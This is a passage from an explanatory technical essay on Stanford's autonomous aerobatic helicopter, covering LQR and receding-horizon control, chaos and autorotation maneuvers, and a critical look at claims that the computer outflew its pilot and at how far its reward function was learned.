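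The cost-to-go is a multiple of $x^2$ at every step, so the computer has to store only one number per step. The same holds when the state has many components, except that the number becomes a matrix. Todorov (2014) gives the general formulas in lecture slides. If the dynamics are $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$ and the cost is $x^{\mathsf T}Qx+u^{\mathsf T}Ru$, then the best control is $u_t=-L_tx_t$, with

$$L_t = (R+B^{\mathsf T}V_{t+1}B)^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}V_{t+1}A, \qquad V_t = Q + A^{\mathsf T}V_{t+1}(A-BL_t).$$

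$L_t$ holds the *gains*, which set how strongly each control responds to each error, and $V_t$ defines the cost-to-go. The reward weights enter through $Q$ and $R$. If the penalty on control inputs in the example were ten times larger, the controller would remove about 27% of the error per step in a long flight, instead of 62%. Todorov also points out that the gains do not depend on the amount of random noise. With linear dynamics, gusts raise the cost-to-go but do not change the best response to a given error.

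A real helicopter can't change its height directly, because thrust changes its acceleration. Ademola-Idowu and Shi (2018), in *Linear Dynamics and LQG*, use a helicopter moving to a new height as their introductory example, with both height and vertical speed in the state. If the cost is the squared height error plus the squared net acceleration, and the steps are short, the best rule for a long flight is approximately

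$$a = -h - 1.41\,v ,$$

where $h$ is the height error in meters, $v$ the vertical speed and $a$ the acceleration. A helicopter that starts at rest one meter too low accelerates upward at 1 m/s². By the time it has covered half the distance it is climbing at about 0.44 m/s, and the rule gives $0.50-0.62=-0.12$ m/s². The helicopter is already braking, although nobody wrote a rule for when to brake. The braking follows from minimizing the total cost.

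### A different controller for every moment

The effect of a control changes during an aerobatic maneuver. Thrust affects height in proportion to the cosine of the tilt angle, so in the one-dimensional example $B$ would be 1 when the helicopter is upright, 0 when it is on its side and −1 when it is inverted.

The table compares three steps of hovering with three steps of an imaginary half flip. The costs are the same in both cases.

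| Step | Hover: effect of thrust on height | Hover: gain | Half flip: effect of thrust on height | Half flip: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 0.62 | +1 (upright) | 0.71 |
| Second | +1 | 0.60 | 0 (on its side) | 0 |
| Third | +1 | 0.50 | −1 (inverted) | −0.50 |

When the helicopter is on its side, the controller doesn't respond to a height error because thrust can't correct it. It responds to the same error with the opposite thrust when the helicopter is inverted. The first gain is larger than in a hover because no correction will be possible at the next step. Flips require this kind of planning ahead, and the backward calculation produces it automatically.

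For the real helicopter, the computer calculated $A$ and $B$ for each moment by approximating that moment's local model as linear near the planned flight. It again used Gauss–Newton LQR. With suitable step sizes, this method converges to a solution that no small change can improve, though a very different one might be better.

The inferred target trajectories made this calculation easier than it had been in 2006. Because the inference also corrected the baseline model, the helicopter could in principle fly the target exactly under the corrected model. One pass of LQR is then enough, and Abbeel and colleagues report successful flights with it. They still ran LQR repeatedly because each refit of the local models left the old target slightly inconsistent with the new model. The hand-written flips had needed the gradual change from easy to true dynamics, but the inferred targets needed it only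 occasionally to prevent a failure.

According to Coates and colleagues, the new reward function penalized departures from the target's states, from its control settings, and from the changes in those settings between steps. The pilot's demonstrations had supplied both the states and the control settings, so reversing the collective was not penalized when it was part of the maneuver. The two-phase design of 2006 had achieved the same result by planning the large control movements first.

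The group described the orientation error as the single rotation that would turn the target orientation into the actual one, written as a vector along the axis of rotation, with length equal to the angle. Roll, pitch and heading are the usual description, but when the nose points straight up or down, as it does twice in every flip, roll and heading become rotations about the same axis. The vector is also more directly related to the rotation rates than those angles are, so linear approximations based on it were more accurate.

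Abbeel and colleagues looked for simple patterns in the resulting cost-to-go functions, which depended on 17 quantities. Six combinations of these quantities typically accounted for 97% of the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how steeply the cost rises in different directions. But the group found no combinations that dominated consistently along the trajectory, so there was apparently no short list of errors that mattered most throughout a routine.

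### Recomputing the controller during the flight

The computer could calculate all these gains before takeoff, but the linear approximations behind them are accurate only near the planned flight. If a gust tilts the helicopter 40 degrees further than planned, its thrust points 40 degrees away from the direction used to calculate the gains, and the error can cause larger errors, as the heading errors did in the early funnels.

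The group used receding-horizon control. Every twentieth of a second, the computer reran Gauss–Newton LQR from the helicopter's current state over the next two seconds, or 40 steps. The helicopter flew under the new controller until the next run. The linear approximations therefore always described a flight that began at the helicopter's real state.

A plan that simply stopped after two seconds could be shortsighted. It might save effort by letting the helicopter pick up a dangerous speed just before the end, since the consequences would come later. The computer therefore added the cost-to-go from the calculation before takeoff, $V_{t+40}$, to the cost of the plan:

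$$\sum_{k=0}^{39} c_{t+k} \;+\; V_{t+40}(s_{t+40}),$$

where $c_{t+k}$ is the cost of one step and $s_{t+40}$ the state in which the plan ends.

This estimate of later costs is reliable only near the target trajectory, so the plan has to be long enough to bring the helicopter most of the way back. In the group's simulations, the helicopter had usually returned completely after five seconds, so that length would have been ideal. Two seconds brought it about 80% of the way back. A helicopter blown 5 m off course by a gust would therefore end a two-second plan about 1 m off, where the estimate was good enough.

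A five-second horizon would have required two and a half times as many steps, and the computer had only 50 milliseconds for each update. Even with the shorter horizon, the controller used the dynamics model about 2,600 times per update, which left time for three or four rounds of Gauss–Newton LQR. To get more from those rounds, the computer started from the solution it had found in the previous update, which was usually almost right. The hardest maneuvers, the tic-toc and chaos, gained much more from the extra rounds than they would have from a longer horizon.

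When the calculation did not converge in time, the computer used the gains from before takeoff for that step and restarted the calculation at the next one. The restarted calculation moved from the easy dynamics to the true ones, as in 2006, but in only three stages, with the mixing weight $\alpha$ at 0.99, 0.5 and 0.

### Calm air and wind

To find out how much the recomputation mattered, the group flew the second airshow repeatedly with horizons of two seconds, one second and zero. With a horizon of zero, the helicopter used only the gains computed before takeoff. In wind below 5 mph, the helicopter completed the airshow with all three settings, but shorter horizons led to significantly higher cost. Abbeel and colleagues do not give the costs, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

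Still, the zero-second flights show that the target trajectory, the local models and a fixed set of gains were enough to fly an entire airshow in calm weather. The recomputation made the flying more accurate, but it wasn't necessary as long as nothing pushed the helicopter far from the plan.

On days with winds of around 20 mph (about 9 m/s), the group saw the receding-horizon controller complete maneuvers that were impossible without it. That wind speed is well above the speed at which the group had flown its funnels. In one tic-toc, the wind blew the helicopter so far away that it had to turn inward by 90 degrees to get back. Fixed gains could not have produced this turn because they are based on a flight in which the helicopter faces the planned direction. This evidence is less systematic than the calm-air test because the group describes what it observed and does not report how often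 each controller succeeded.

No theorem covers these conditions. LQR controllers have some general guarantees, such as remaining stable when the controls are somewhat stronger or weaker than the model predicts. Abbeel and colleagues point out that these guarantees do not deal specifically with changes in a helicopter's mass, its engine or the density of the air, or cover whatever the recomputation adds. The group relied instead on simulations and many successful flights.

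### Building chaos from flips

Chaos was too much for this controller, because the fast spin about the vertical axis made the dynamics too nonlinear and too unpredictable.

At 320 degrees per second, the helicopter turns 640 degrees during a two-second plan, or nearly twice around. The cyclic controls tip it relative to its own nose, so their effect depends on where the nose will be pointing. If the helicopter spins 10% more slowly than predicted, it is 64 degrees behind by the end of the plan, and a push that should tip it north tips it mostly east or west. A somewhat larger error would tip it south, and linear approximations are useless when small errors in the spin rate can reverse a control's effect.

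The helicopter's blades sweep out a circle, called the rotor disk, so their thrust depends on which way the disk faces and not on where the tail points. To flip in place, the controller only has to turn the disk correctly, so the group's solution can handle the spin separately. Abbeel and colleagues loosely compare the idea to feedback linearization, an established technique that cancels a system's nonlinearities so that linear methods can control the rest.

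Any rotation of the helicopter between two steps splits into two parts,

$$\Delta q = [\Delta q]_{xy}\,[\Delta q]_z ,$$

where $[\Delta q]_z$ is pure spin about the rotor's axis and $[\Delta q]_{xy}$ is the part that tilts the disk. The group removed the spin from the target trajectory, from the dynamics model and from the cost. What remained was a flip without a nose or a tail.

Without a nose, however, "forward" cyclic has no meaning. The new model therefore assumed that the controller could directly command rotational accelerations about three axes fixed to the ground. Only two of these are needed to tilt a disk. The third component, spin about the disk's own axis, changed nothing in the new model but still cost something, so the optimization never used it. In flight, the system then worked as follows:

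1. The receding-horizon controller planned the motion of the disk and produced the desired rotation rates relative to the ground.
2. The computer converted these rates to the helicopter's own axes, using the direction in which the nose was pointing at that moment.
3. It corrected them for the spin that would take place before the next update.
4. A separate controller for each axis, also a receding-horizon LQR, found the cyclic and tail-rotor inputs that would produce the corrected rates.

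The third step is necessary because the controls stay fixed for a twentieth of a second while the helicopter keeps turning underneath them. At 320 degrees per second, it turns 16 degrees in that time. A command that points in the right direction at the start of the step points 16 degrees away from it at the end, and 8 degrees away on average. The group therefore turned each command back by half the expected rotation:

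$$\omega_{xy} = R\!\left(-\tfrac12\,\omega_z\,\Delta t\right)\hat\omega_{xy}.$$

Here $\hat\omega_{xy}$ is the command before the correction, $\omega_z$ is the spin rate, and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. $R$ is a rotation by the angle in brackets, in this case 8 degrees. The corrected command starts 8 degrees to one side of the intended direction and ends 8 degrees to the other, so the sideways errors cancel.

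An eight-degree error would point the same way at every step, putting about 14% of each commanded rotation (the sine of 8 degrees) into the wrong axis. In a flip at 200 degrees per second, the disk would turn about the wrong axis at 28 degrees per second, and the feedback would have to correct for this throughout the maneuver.

The group first flew ordinary flips and rolls with the new controller. When the group set the desired spin to zero, the tail still drifted slowly because nothing held it in one direction. The rotor disk kept flipping about the same axis while the body gradually changed from flipping to rolling. The group only had to command a steady spin of 320 degrees per second to turn this into chaos. Its plot of one sustained chaos covers more than 40 seconds, or over 35 turns.

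A steady spin also avoids the rhythm that human pilots tend to fall into, unless the spin and flip rates happen to be in a simple ratio. At 160 degrees of flip per second, for example, the helicopter would spin exactly twice per flip and keep returning to the same orientations. The article does not describe how the group checked for such repetition.

The pilot contributed the in-place flip to chaos. The researchers combined it with a spin and redesigned the model and cost function for the new maneuver. Garett Oku's own chaos flights in the published logs could not have served as demonstrations, because they came nine months after the computer first flew chaos.

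### Landing without engine power

The group had pilot demonstrations of landing without engine power, known as autorotation, but deliberately changed what the pilot had done. Abbeel and colleagues note that pilots also use autorotation when the tail rotor fails. Without the tail rotor, the engine's torque would spin the helicopter's body around, and disengaging the engine removes that torque.

With the engine disengaged, nothing holds the rotor at a constant speed, so the group added the rotor speed $\Omega$ to the helicopter's state and fitted an equation for how it changes:

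$$\dot\Omega = D_5 + C_5\Omega + E_5u_4 + F_5\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2} + G_5(u_1^2+u_2^2).$$

The terms after the constant depend on the rotor's current speed, the collective $u_4$, the helicopter's forward and sideways speed, and the size of the cyclic inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$. Raising the collective increases both lift and drag on the blades, so without an engine it uses up the rotor's energy. A magnet on the rotor shaft and a magnetic sensor on the body measured the rotor speed, and a sonar unit measured the distance to the ground.

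Collecting data to fit the autorotation model was risky because the large stick movements the group had used for its other models can slow an unpowered rotor until the helicopter is uncontrollable. The group therefore wrote the equations so that the controls' effects were proportional to rotor speed. It could then learn those effects mainly from ten minutes of powered flight with large control sweeps, and it added ten minutes of autorotations in which the pilot made small, gentle sweeps. When the rotor turns at 1,150 revolutions per minute in the glide, compared with about 1,700 under power, each control has 68% of its normal effect in this model. The rotor's stored energy, which grows with the square of its speed, is then less than half its normal value.

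The air near the ground was harder to model, because a helicopter gains lift when the air it pushes down meets the surface. The group could not collect useful data there, since large control inputs close to the ground are dangerous. The group found that adding a fixed vertical offset, estimated from flight data, was enough for landing.

The controller divided the maneuver into three phases:

| Phase | Begins | Target |
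|---|---|---|
| Glide | when the engine goes to idle | 1,150 revolutions per minute, 8 m/s forward, 5 m/s downward, body level |
| Flare | 9 m above the ground | a slowed-down version of the pilot's best flare, ending with no horizontal speed |
| Landing | 0.5 m above the ground | no speed, body level |

The glide is a steady condition, so it needed no trajectory. The group chose its target values by hand, based on the pilot's typical glides. In separate tests of long glides, the rotor usually stayed within 30 revolutions per minute of its 1,200 target. The landing phase was also simple to specify. The controller's target was a hover, and the helicopter sank the last half meter as the rotor gradually lost speed.

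The flare is the difficult part. A helicopter descending at 5 m/s from 9 m would hit the ground in 1.8 seconds without a flare, and it gets only one chance to slow down. A pilot interviewed in Model Aviation (2015) warns beginners not to raise the collective too soon, because they cannot regain the lost energy so close to the ground.

For the target, the group slowed down the pilot's single best flare. It had a method for combining several demonstrations, but even a perfect estimate of what the pilot intended would have been the wrong target, because the safest way to fly the flare was different for the computer. The pilot, Oku, could judge the helicopter's distance from the ground better than the computer could, but the computer could measure the rotor speed more accurately. Oku therefore preferred to approach fast and pitch back at exactly the right moment to convert forward speed into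 rotor speed, which works well for someone with good timing near the ground. The computer could keep the rotor speed close to its target all the way down, so it needed less forward speed in reserve, and a slower flare left more room for errors in height.

Slowing a recorded flight to 80% of its original pace reduces its speeds to 80% of their original values and its accelerations to 64%. Gravity stays the same, so the recorded tilt and thrust no longer quite fit the motion, and the controller had to correct for the mismatch. Its reward function penalized errors in velocity, rotation rate, height, orientation and rotor speed, but not horizontal position, which presumably left the helicopter free to land wherever the flare ended.

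In each test, the helicopter started from an autonomous hover and flew forward for two seconds before the engine went to idle. It landed without damage in all 25 attempts, and the simulator's predictions were fairly close to the recorded flights. These results are strong evidence that the method worked under these conditions, but not that failures were very rare. A controller that crashed one time in ten would still have about a 7% chance of landing 25 times in a row. The tests also began with a planned power cut at a suitable speed, whereas a real engine can fail in the middle of a flip or too close to the ground.

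The fixed flare height of 9 m depends on the glide being close to its target. At the same constant deceleration, a helicopter descending at 7 m/s needs almost twice as much height to stop as one descending at 5 m/s. In *Flight Dynamic Modeling and Control of an Unmanned Helicopter During Autonomous Autorotation* (2019), Setu and Abhishek made the flare height depend on the descent rate in their own experiments with vertical autorotations, so that a faster descent would still end at nearly zero speed.

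## Did the helicopter fly better than its pilot?

The group's claims about how the computer compared with its pilot vary in strength. In the abstract of their 2008 paper, Coates and colleagues write that "in all cases" the helicopter's performance "exceeds that of our expert helicopter pilot's demonstrations". In the introduction, they write that the controllers fly "as well, and often even better" than the pilot. Abbeel and colleagues keep the milder wording in the abstract of their 2010 article, and in the conclusion they put the helicopter "at the same level as human expert pilots".

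"In all cases" rules out a draw, which "as well" allows. The claims also use different standards. A demonstration is one recorded flight, and the pilot, Garett Oku, may have been capable of better flights than the ten or so he recorded for each routine, so the computer could beat every demonstration and still fall short of his best. The conclusion extends the claim from one pilot to expert pilots in general, but the group reports no comparison with anyone else's aerobatics.

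### Plots, consistency and the pilot's opinion

The main evidence in the 2010 article is a set of plots for five routines: rolls, flips, tic-tocs and the two airshows. For each routine, the plots show three of Oku's demonstrations, the target trajectory and one autonomous flight that the group calls representative. Abbeel and colleagues conclude that the autonomous flights follow the target closely, typically more consistently than the pilot did. They add that Oku agreed the computer had flown better than he had in his demonstrations.

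The Stanford papers give no figure for how far Oku's flights were from the target trajectory, so the computer's RMS error of 1.75 m in the first airshow can't be compared with his. Even with such a figure, the comparison would be biased toward the computer, because its controller was designed to stay close to the target, while Oku flew his demonstrations before the target existed. The target was a kind of average of those demonstrations, so the computer could follow it more closely than Oku had without flying better.

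Suppose that at some point of a routine Oku's flights vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$ around their own average, and that the inferred target lies a distance $b$ from this average. Oku's RMS distance from the target is then

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+b^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 m and $b$ is 2 m (invented numbers), this comes to about 2.2 m. A computer with an error of 2 m would look more accurate than Oku, even though his flights repeat to within about a meter. The comparison is fair if the algorithm moved the target to correct a real fault in Oku's flying, such as sliding downwind during a flip. If the algorithm got Oku's intended path wrong, the computer scores better for following the wrong path.

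Consistency is a better standard because one can measure it by comparing flights with each other, without a target. The plots contain only one autonomous flight per routine, so they can show whether the helicopter keeps returning to the same place while it repeats a flip or a tic-toc, but not how much one airshow differs from the next. The computer's flights did repeat closely enough to improve the local models, which is further evidence that it flew consistently. The claim is probably right, but the group never published the obvious test, which is to have the pilot and the computer each fly the same routine several times and compare the spread.

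Oku's opinion is useful because only he knew what the demonstrations were meant to look like, which the plots can't show. He also told Oremus that the helicopter flew more smoothly and consistently than he could, and an expert has little reason to exaggerate a computer's advantage over him. But Oku built helicopters for the project and knew which flights were the computer's, so he may have been biased.

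Neither main paper reports any judging by people outside the group or by people who did not know who was flying. Experienced pilots could have rated animations of the human and autonomous flights without knowing who had flown each one. Coates and colleagues posted animations of both on the web page for the 2008 paper, with the autonomous flights shown separately, beside the inferred target.

In Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*, Eric Feron, who had led the MIT helicopter team, says that the Stanford helicopter's range of maneuvers is by far the largest in the field and that the learning method is even more impressive. He is comparing it with other autonomous helicopters and does not rate its flying against Oku's.

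The evidence best supports the narrow claim that the computer flew rehearsed routines more precisely and repeatably than Oku had demonstrated them. Part of this advantage probably came from the cameras and gyroscopes that measured the helicopter's motion, which Oku had to judge by eye.

Oku was far more versatile than the computer. Coates told Live Science that Oku could pick up any helicopter, even an unfamiliar one, and fly amazing aerobatics with it. The computer first needed flight data to model the helicopter and demonstrations of the routine.

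### The improvement since 2006

The group did publish figures comparing the new system with its earlier one. In the 2006 rolls, the helicopter's position had a standard deviation of about 4.6 m, more than three times the helicopter's length. With the new system, this fell to about 2.3 m, less than twice its length. Coates and colleagues measured the spread in the plane perpendicular to the roll axis, because the rotor's thrust stays in that plane throughout a roll and errors in thrust show up there. The figures exclude drift along the axis.

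This measure is fairer than distance from the inferred target because both systems were trying to roll in place. The group could also have calculated it for Oku's rolls from its existing recordings, but neither paper gives the figure. In the 2010 article, Abbeel and colleagues say only that the 2006 flips and rolls were significantly worse than the pilot's.

The new system's position varied less even though it used less collective overall, which roughly means that it used less energy. Controllers can often hold a position more tightly, but by working the controls harder. One likely reason for the improvement in both is that the old controller was tracking a path that no helicopter could fly. The flips also improved in both respects, although the papers show this only in plots.

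The improvement is large, but the group had changed much of the system in between:

| | Flips and rolls of 2006 | Flips and rolls of the 2008 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Target trajectory | Written by hand | Inferred from several demonstrations and advice |
| Dynamics model | One baseline model, fitted to upright flight | Local models, fitted to the maneuver itself |
| Controller | Computed before takeoff | Recomputed at every step for the next two seconds |
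| Control rate | 10 times a second | 20 times a second |
| Position sensing | Satellite receivers, later three cameras | Cameras |
| Pilot | Benedict Tse | Garett Oku |

Any of these changes could have reduced the spread. At a flip rate of 200 degrees per second, for example, the helicopter turns 20 degrees between commands at the old control rate and 10 degrees at the new one. Coates told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that faster processors had greatly helped the project by making 20 commands a second possible. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better hardware.

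The change of pilot matters because Oku's demonstrations largely determined the new target trajectory, whereas the 2006 target did not come from Tse's flying. A more skillful pilot would therefore have produced a better target.

Two measurements cannot show how much each change contributed. The new target alone might have halved the spread, or three changes might each have reduced it by about 21%, since $0.79^3 \approx 0.5$. Some changes may also have helped only in combination. For instance, the local models are most accurate near the path the pilot flew, so they would have been less useful with a hand-written target that followed a different path. To separate the effects of just the target, the model and the controller, the group would have had to fly up to $2^3=8$ combinations, and it reports results for two.

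Other flights give some idea of the separate effects of the model and the controller. When the group refitted the local models and left the airshow's target unchanged, the position error fell by 47%, nearly the same proportional improvement as in the rolls. A better model can therefore make a large difference by itself. The test of different planning horizons also shows that recomputing the controller was not essential in calm air. But both results come from airshows, so they do not show how much the model and the controller each contributed to the improvement in the rolls.

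### One demonstration or several?

The most useful missing comparison is between a target taken from one demonstration and a target inferred from several. Combining demonstrations is the central idea of the 2008 paper, and the group seems to have had the flights needed to test that idea. Stanford University lists the flips and rolls of June 2007 as learned from a single demonstration, which would have made them the natural comparison, but the main papers give no position errors for them.

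If rolls flown from a single demonstration already had a spread of 2.5 m, most of the gain over 2006 would have come from replacing a hand-written trajectory with a recorded flight, and combining several flights would have added little. If the spread was 4 m, inferring the trajectory from several flights could account for much more of the gain. The comparison would need the same model and controller in both cases, because time-aligned demonstrations also provide more data for the local models.

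A test on rolls alone could also underestimate how much the inference helps, since an expert can probably fly a good roll more easily than a good airshow. The best recording of a long routine may contain an excellent loop and a poor hurricane, and combining flights could correct the hurricane. The group's plots of rounder, more regular loops suggest that this happened, but they do not show how much it improved the flying.

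### How reliable was it?

A helicopter can fly more accurately than its pilot and still fail more often. In the 2010 article, Abbeel and colleagues describe their system as "nearly as reliable as a human pilot" for most of the maneuvers, a more modest claim than the one in their abstract. They base the reliability claim on many successful flights and extensive testing in simulation.

This is part of their reply to the question of whether the controller has any formal guarantees. They argue that a record of successful flights is also the only guarantee for human pilots performing the same maneuvers. They add that pilots also need a short time to get used to a modified aircraft, just as the computer needs new flight data to correct its model.

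The argument is a reasonable answer to someone who demands a mathematical proof. Nobody can prove that Oku will complete a tic-toc, and people still let Oku fly. But if the flight record has to take the place of a proof, the record matters, and the group did not publish one for the aerobatics. It did not report how many flips, tic-tocs or airshows the helicopter attempted with the finished system, how many it completed, or how often the safety pilot had to take over. The only flights with such a count are the 25 autorotation landings.

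The number of attempts matters because, as with the landings, even a perfect record can hide occasional failures. If all of $n$ independent attempts succeed, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

The group would have needed about 300 successful airshows in a row to show that the helicopter fails less than once in a hundred. A safety pilot could also take over in time to prevent a crash, so an undamaged helicopter does not mean that the computer completed the flight.

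The group used about half of Oku's demonstrations, which gives a rough indication of Oku's consistency. The unused flights weren't necessarily failures, since a flight too untidy to learn from may still end in a safe landing. This suggests how the computer could be more consistent than Oku but slightly less reliable. For example, Oku might fly five good routines and five mediocre ones and land every time, while the computer might fly nine excellent routines and have to hand over control in the tenth.

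Outside a hobby field, people want more than a record of successful flights. Omead Amidi, a helicopter researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Communications of the ACM that helicopters are allowed to fly over people because everything about them is regulated. Autonomous helicopters had no comparable rules at the time. Amidi judged them by whether he would fly one over his daughter's head, and he was not yet willing to.

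### Where the computer could fly

The aerobatic helicopter also depended on equipment that Oku did not need. The group had to calibrate its ground cameras by moving an accurate satellite receiver through their view, and the helicopter then had to stay in view of at least two of the cameras. In the notes to the flight logs of August 2008, Abbeel and colleagues warn that the state estimates may be unreliable while the cameras have lost the helicopter, and shortly before and after. The cameras also could not see the helicopter on the ground, so they supplied valid positions only from some time after takeoff.

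The flight computer was also on the ground, and a safety pilot stood by. These conditions don't make the aerobatics less difficult, but they limit the comparison with Oku to flights at a prepared field.

The computer was also limited to routines prepared in advance. Abbeel and colleagues write that the helicopter would not need a new demonstration for every mission. They propose teaching it a library of short maneuvers, from which a separate planning program would choose a sequence. The program would need to account for which maneuvers can follow which, since a helicopter that ends one maneuver upside down and moving fast cannot go straight into another that starts from a level hover. In the airshows, the pilot had already chosen the order and flown the transitions.

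## How much of the success came from inferring a reward function?

For the airshows, the group took the path, timing and order of the maneuvers from the pilot's flights. If the target trajectory is part of the reward function, the group inferred most of that function from the pilot, and its best results depended on this. If inferring a reward function instead means learning what the pilot values, including which errors the pilot would accept to avoid others, the group did little of it. It set those trade-offs largely by hand, and they seem to have mattered little once it had a good target trajectory.

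### Two uses of the term

The group's papers sometimes treat inferring a trajectory as learning a reward function and sometimes distinguish the two. In their 2010 article, Abbeel and colleagues describe their method for inferring a trajectory under the heading "Learning a Reward Function from Multiple Demonstrations". But they also write there that inverse reinforcement learning extracts a reward function "(rather than a trajectory)" from demonstrations, which distinguishes it from their own method. Coates and colleagues had made the same distinction in 2008, when they described their work as having "strong similarities" with inverse reinforcement learning.

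Coates, Abbeel and Ng described the system again in *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, a 2009 article in Communications of the ACM, where they connect inverse reinforcement learning with a different step, choosing the reward weights. In the same issue, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Lawrence Saul use the term more broadly in a commentary, *The Ultimate Pilot Program*. They write that the reward function specifies which trajectories are desirable and how to penalize deviations from them. In their account, both are implicit in the pilot's behavior and its variability, and the group built its generative model to deal with that variability. Russell's view carries some weight because he and Ng had published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000.

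The narrower meaning fits a question Abbeel raised in the abstract of a talk at the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania: what is the objective function for "flying well"? A full answer would let a computer evaluate a new flight, whereas a target trajectory only lets it measure how closely a flight follows one path.

### What the target fixes

The reward function of the later system penalized three kinds of deviation from the target: in the states, in the controls, and in the changes of the controls between steps. For time step $t$, one can write it as

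$$r_t = -(s_t-s^*_t)^{\mathsf T}Q\,(s_t-s^*_t) - (u_t-u^*_t)^{\mathsf T}R\,(u_t-u^*_t) - (\Delta u_t-\Delta u^*_t)^{\mathsf T}P\,(\Delta u_t-\Delta u^*_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $u_t$ holds the controls, $\Delta u_t$ is the change in the controls, and the asterisks mark the target's values. The matrices $Q$, $R$ and $P$ hold the reward weights. Multiplying out the first term gives

$$-s_t^{\mathsf T}Qs_t + 2\,s_t^{*\mathsf T}Qs_t - s_t^{*\mathsf T}Qs^*_t .$$

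The last part is a constant that the helicopter cannot affect. The target determines which state has the highest reward, and the weights determine how steeply the reward falls away from that state.

The target trajectory also contains far more numbers than there are reward weights. At the later system's control rate, a 30-second routine has 600 steps, each with twelve state values and four controls, so its target consists of 9,600 numbers. The 2009 article mentions 21 features, each with a weight. These counts exaggerate the difference, because neighboring steps of a trajectory are nearly alike.

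A better reason to say that the target fixes most of the reward is that changing the weights need not change the best flight. If the helicopter can fly the target exactly and nothing disturbs it, every term is zero at every step, and no other flight can score higher because the terms are never positive. This holds for any weights that penalize every error, so the target would still be the best flight if the penalty on position were multiplied by a thousand.

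In this sense, the inferred trajectory sets the controller's goal, as an inferred reward function should. But the broad definition also covers much older and simpler methods. An engineer who records one flight and builds a controller to follow it has likewise chosen which path gets the highest reward. If that counts as inverse reinforcement learning, the term no longer distinguishes learning what an expert wants from following a recorded path.

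### Why the weights mattered less with a good target

The weights matter more when no helicopter can fly the target. In the following invented example, a flip has a height error $h$ and a rotation error $q$, measured in comparable units. Because of the helicopter's physics, the two have to add up to at least $d$, so reducing one increases the other. The controller minimizes $w_h h^2 + w_q q^2$, which gives

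$$h = \frac{w_q}{w_h+w_q}\,d .$$

| Weight on height : weight on rotation | Height error if $d=2$ | Height error if $d=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 1 : 1 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The effect of the weights shrinks in proportion to $d$. With the impossible target ($d=2$), changing the weights can reduce the height error from 1.8 to 0.2, but with the nearly flyable target, all three sets of weights produce almost the same flight.

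Coates, Abbeel and Ng write in Communications of the ACM that if a penalty's weight is too low, the error may grow until the helicopter enters states that the dynamics model predicts poorly, and if it is too high, the controller may respond with large, unsafe control movements. They call the choice of weights critical for the hand-written flip trajectories of 2006, but less so for the inferred trajectories, for which a wide range of weights worked well.

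Even with a perfect target, the weights still affect how the helicopter returns after a gust. The simple hovering example used earlier to explain LQR, in which the controller can change the height error by any amount in one step, shows why a wide range can work here too:

| Penalty on control, relative to height error | Share of the error removed per step, in a long flight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% |
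| 1 | 62% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 100 | 10% |

A thousandfold change in the relative penalty changes the strength of the response only about tenfold, and all four controllers correct the helicopter's error. Even the weakest removes 86% of it in 20 steps, or one second at the group's control rate. The choice of penalty matters more on a real helicopter, because a strong response to delayed, noisy measurements can make it oscillate, as happened during the flips in 2006.

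The group reported this insensitivity as an impression from its flights, and neither the 2009 nor the 2010 article gives the range of weights it tried or the resulting errors. Abbeel and colleagues call the nearly flyable target only the likely reason. By then, the group also had local models and was recomputing the controller during flight, and both could have made a poor choice of weights less harmful. The argument from the formula is strong, so the target was probably the main reason, but the flights do not separate its effect from the effects of the other two.

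### How the group chose the weights

The introduction to the 2009 article makes the reward weights sound more learned than they were. It lists "reward parameters" among the things learned from the demonstrations, and a later section is headed "Learning reward function parameters". But that section describes the same method as in 2006, in which the group adjusted the weights by hand, using the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm as a guide.

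The pilot's flights had some influence on the reward weights, through the researchers' judgment. For example, if the controller consistently used larger control inputs than the pilot but had a smaller position error, the researchers would increase the penalty on control inputs and reduce the penalty on position error.

This procedure cannot explain why the computer flew better than the demonstrations. In the example, it would make the controller's position error larger, and so closer to the pilot's. A controller that matched the pilot on every feature would fly about as accurately as the pilot and work the controls about as hard. To hold its position better than the pilot did, the computer needed something else, such as a target with some of the pilot's errors removed, a better dynamics model or more precise feedback.

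Coates, Abbeel and Ng add in a footnote that a much simpler method, scaling the features to about the same magnitude, is often sufficient. If position errors are typically 2 m and errors in the collective are typically 0.1, weights of $1/2^2=0.25$ and $1/0.1^2=100$ make each contribute about 1 to the penalty. Choosing these weights requires knowing the usual size of each error, but not how much the pilot minds it. If such weights are often good enough, the system can't have depended much on learning the pilot's preferences.

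The group's summaries of its method support the same conclusion. In the 2010 article, Abbeel and colleagues describe learning the trajectory and the dynamics model from the demonstrations, but they tell the reader to "choose" a reward function that penalizes deviation from the trajectory. If a flight is unsatisfactory, the procedure is to refit the dynamics model and recompute the controller without changing the reward function. Abbeel's 2011 slides list learning a target trajectory and learning a dynamics model as separate steps, with no step for learning reward weights. In the 2009 article, the group says that it supplied weights it had "chosen previously" for the flights with inferred trajectories, which suggests that it did not fit new weights to each maneuver.

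### What came from the pilot in each system

| System | Target | Weights | Dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips of 2006 | Written by hand | Set by hand in simulation, with one correction after comparison with the pilot | Fitted to five minutes of the pilot's upright flying |
| Airshows of 2007 and 2008 | Inferred from several demonstrations, with added advice for at least the first airshow | Set by hand, with the pilot's flights as a guide | Baseline model from the pilot's flights; local models from demonstrations and autonomous flights |
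| Chaos | In-place flips from the pilot, combined with a spin rate chosen by the group | Cost function redesigned by the group to ignore the spin | Learned model, rewritten by the group to leave out the spin |
| Autorotation | Glide values and landing target set by hand; flare slowed down from the pilot's best | Penalties chosen by the group | Fitted to the pilot's powered flights and autorotations |

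For all four systems, the group fitted the dynamics model to real flights, beginning with the pilot's. For three of them, it also used the pilot's flights to set the target. None of the papers reports that an algorithm computed the final reward weights for any of these systems from demonstrations.

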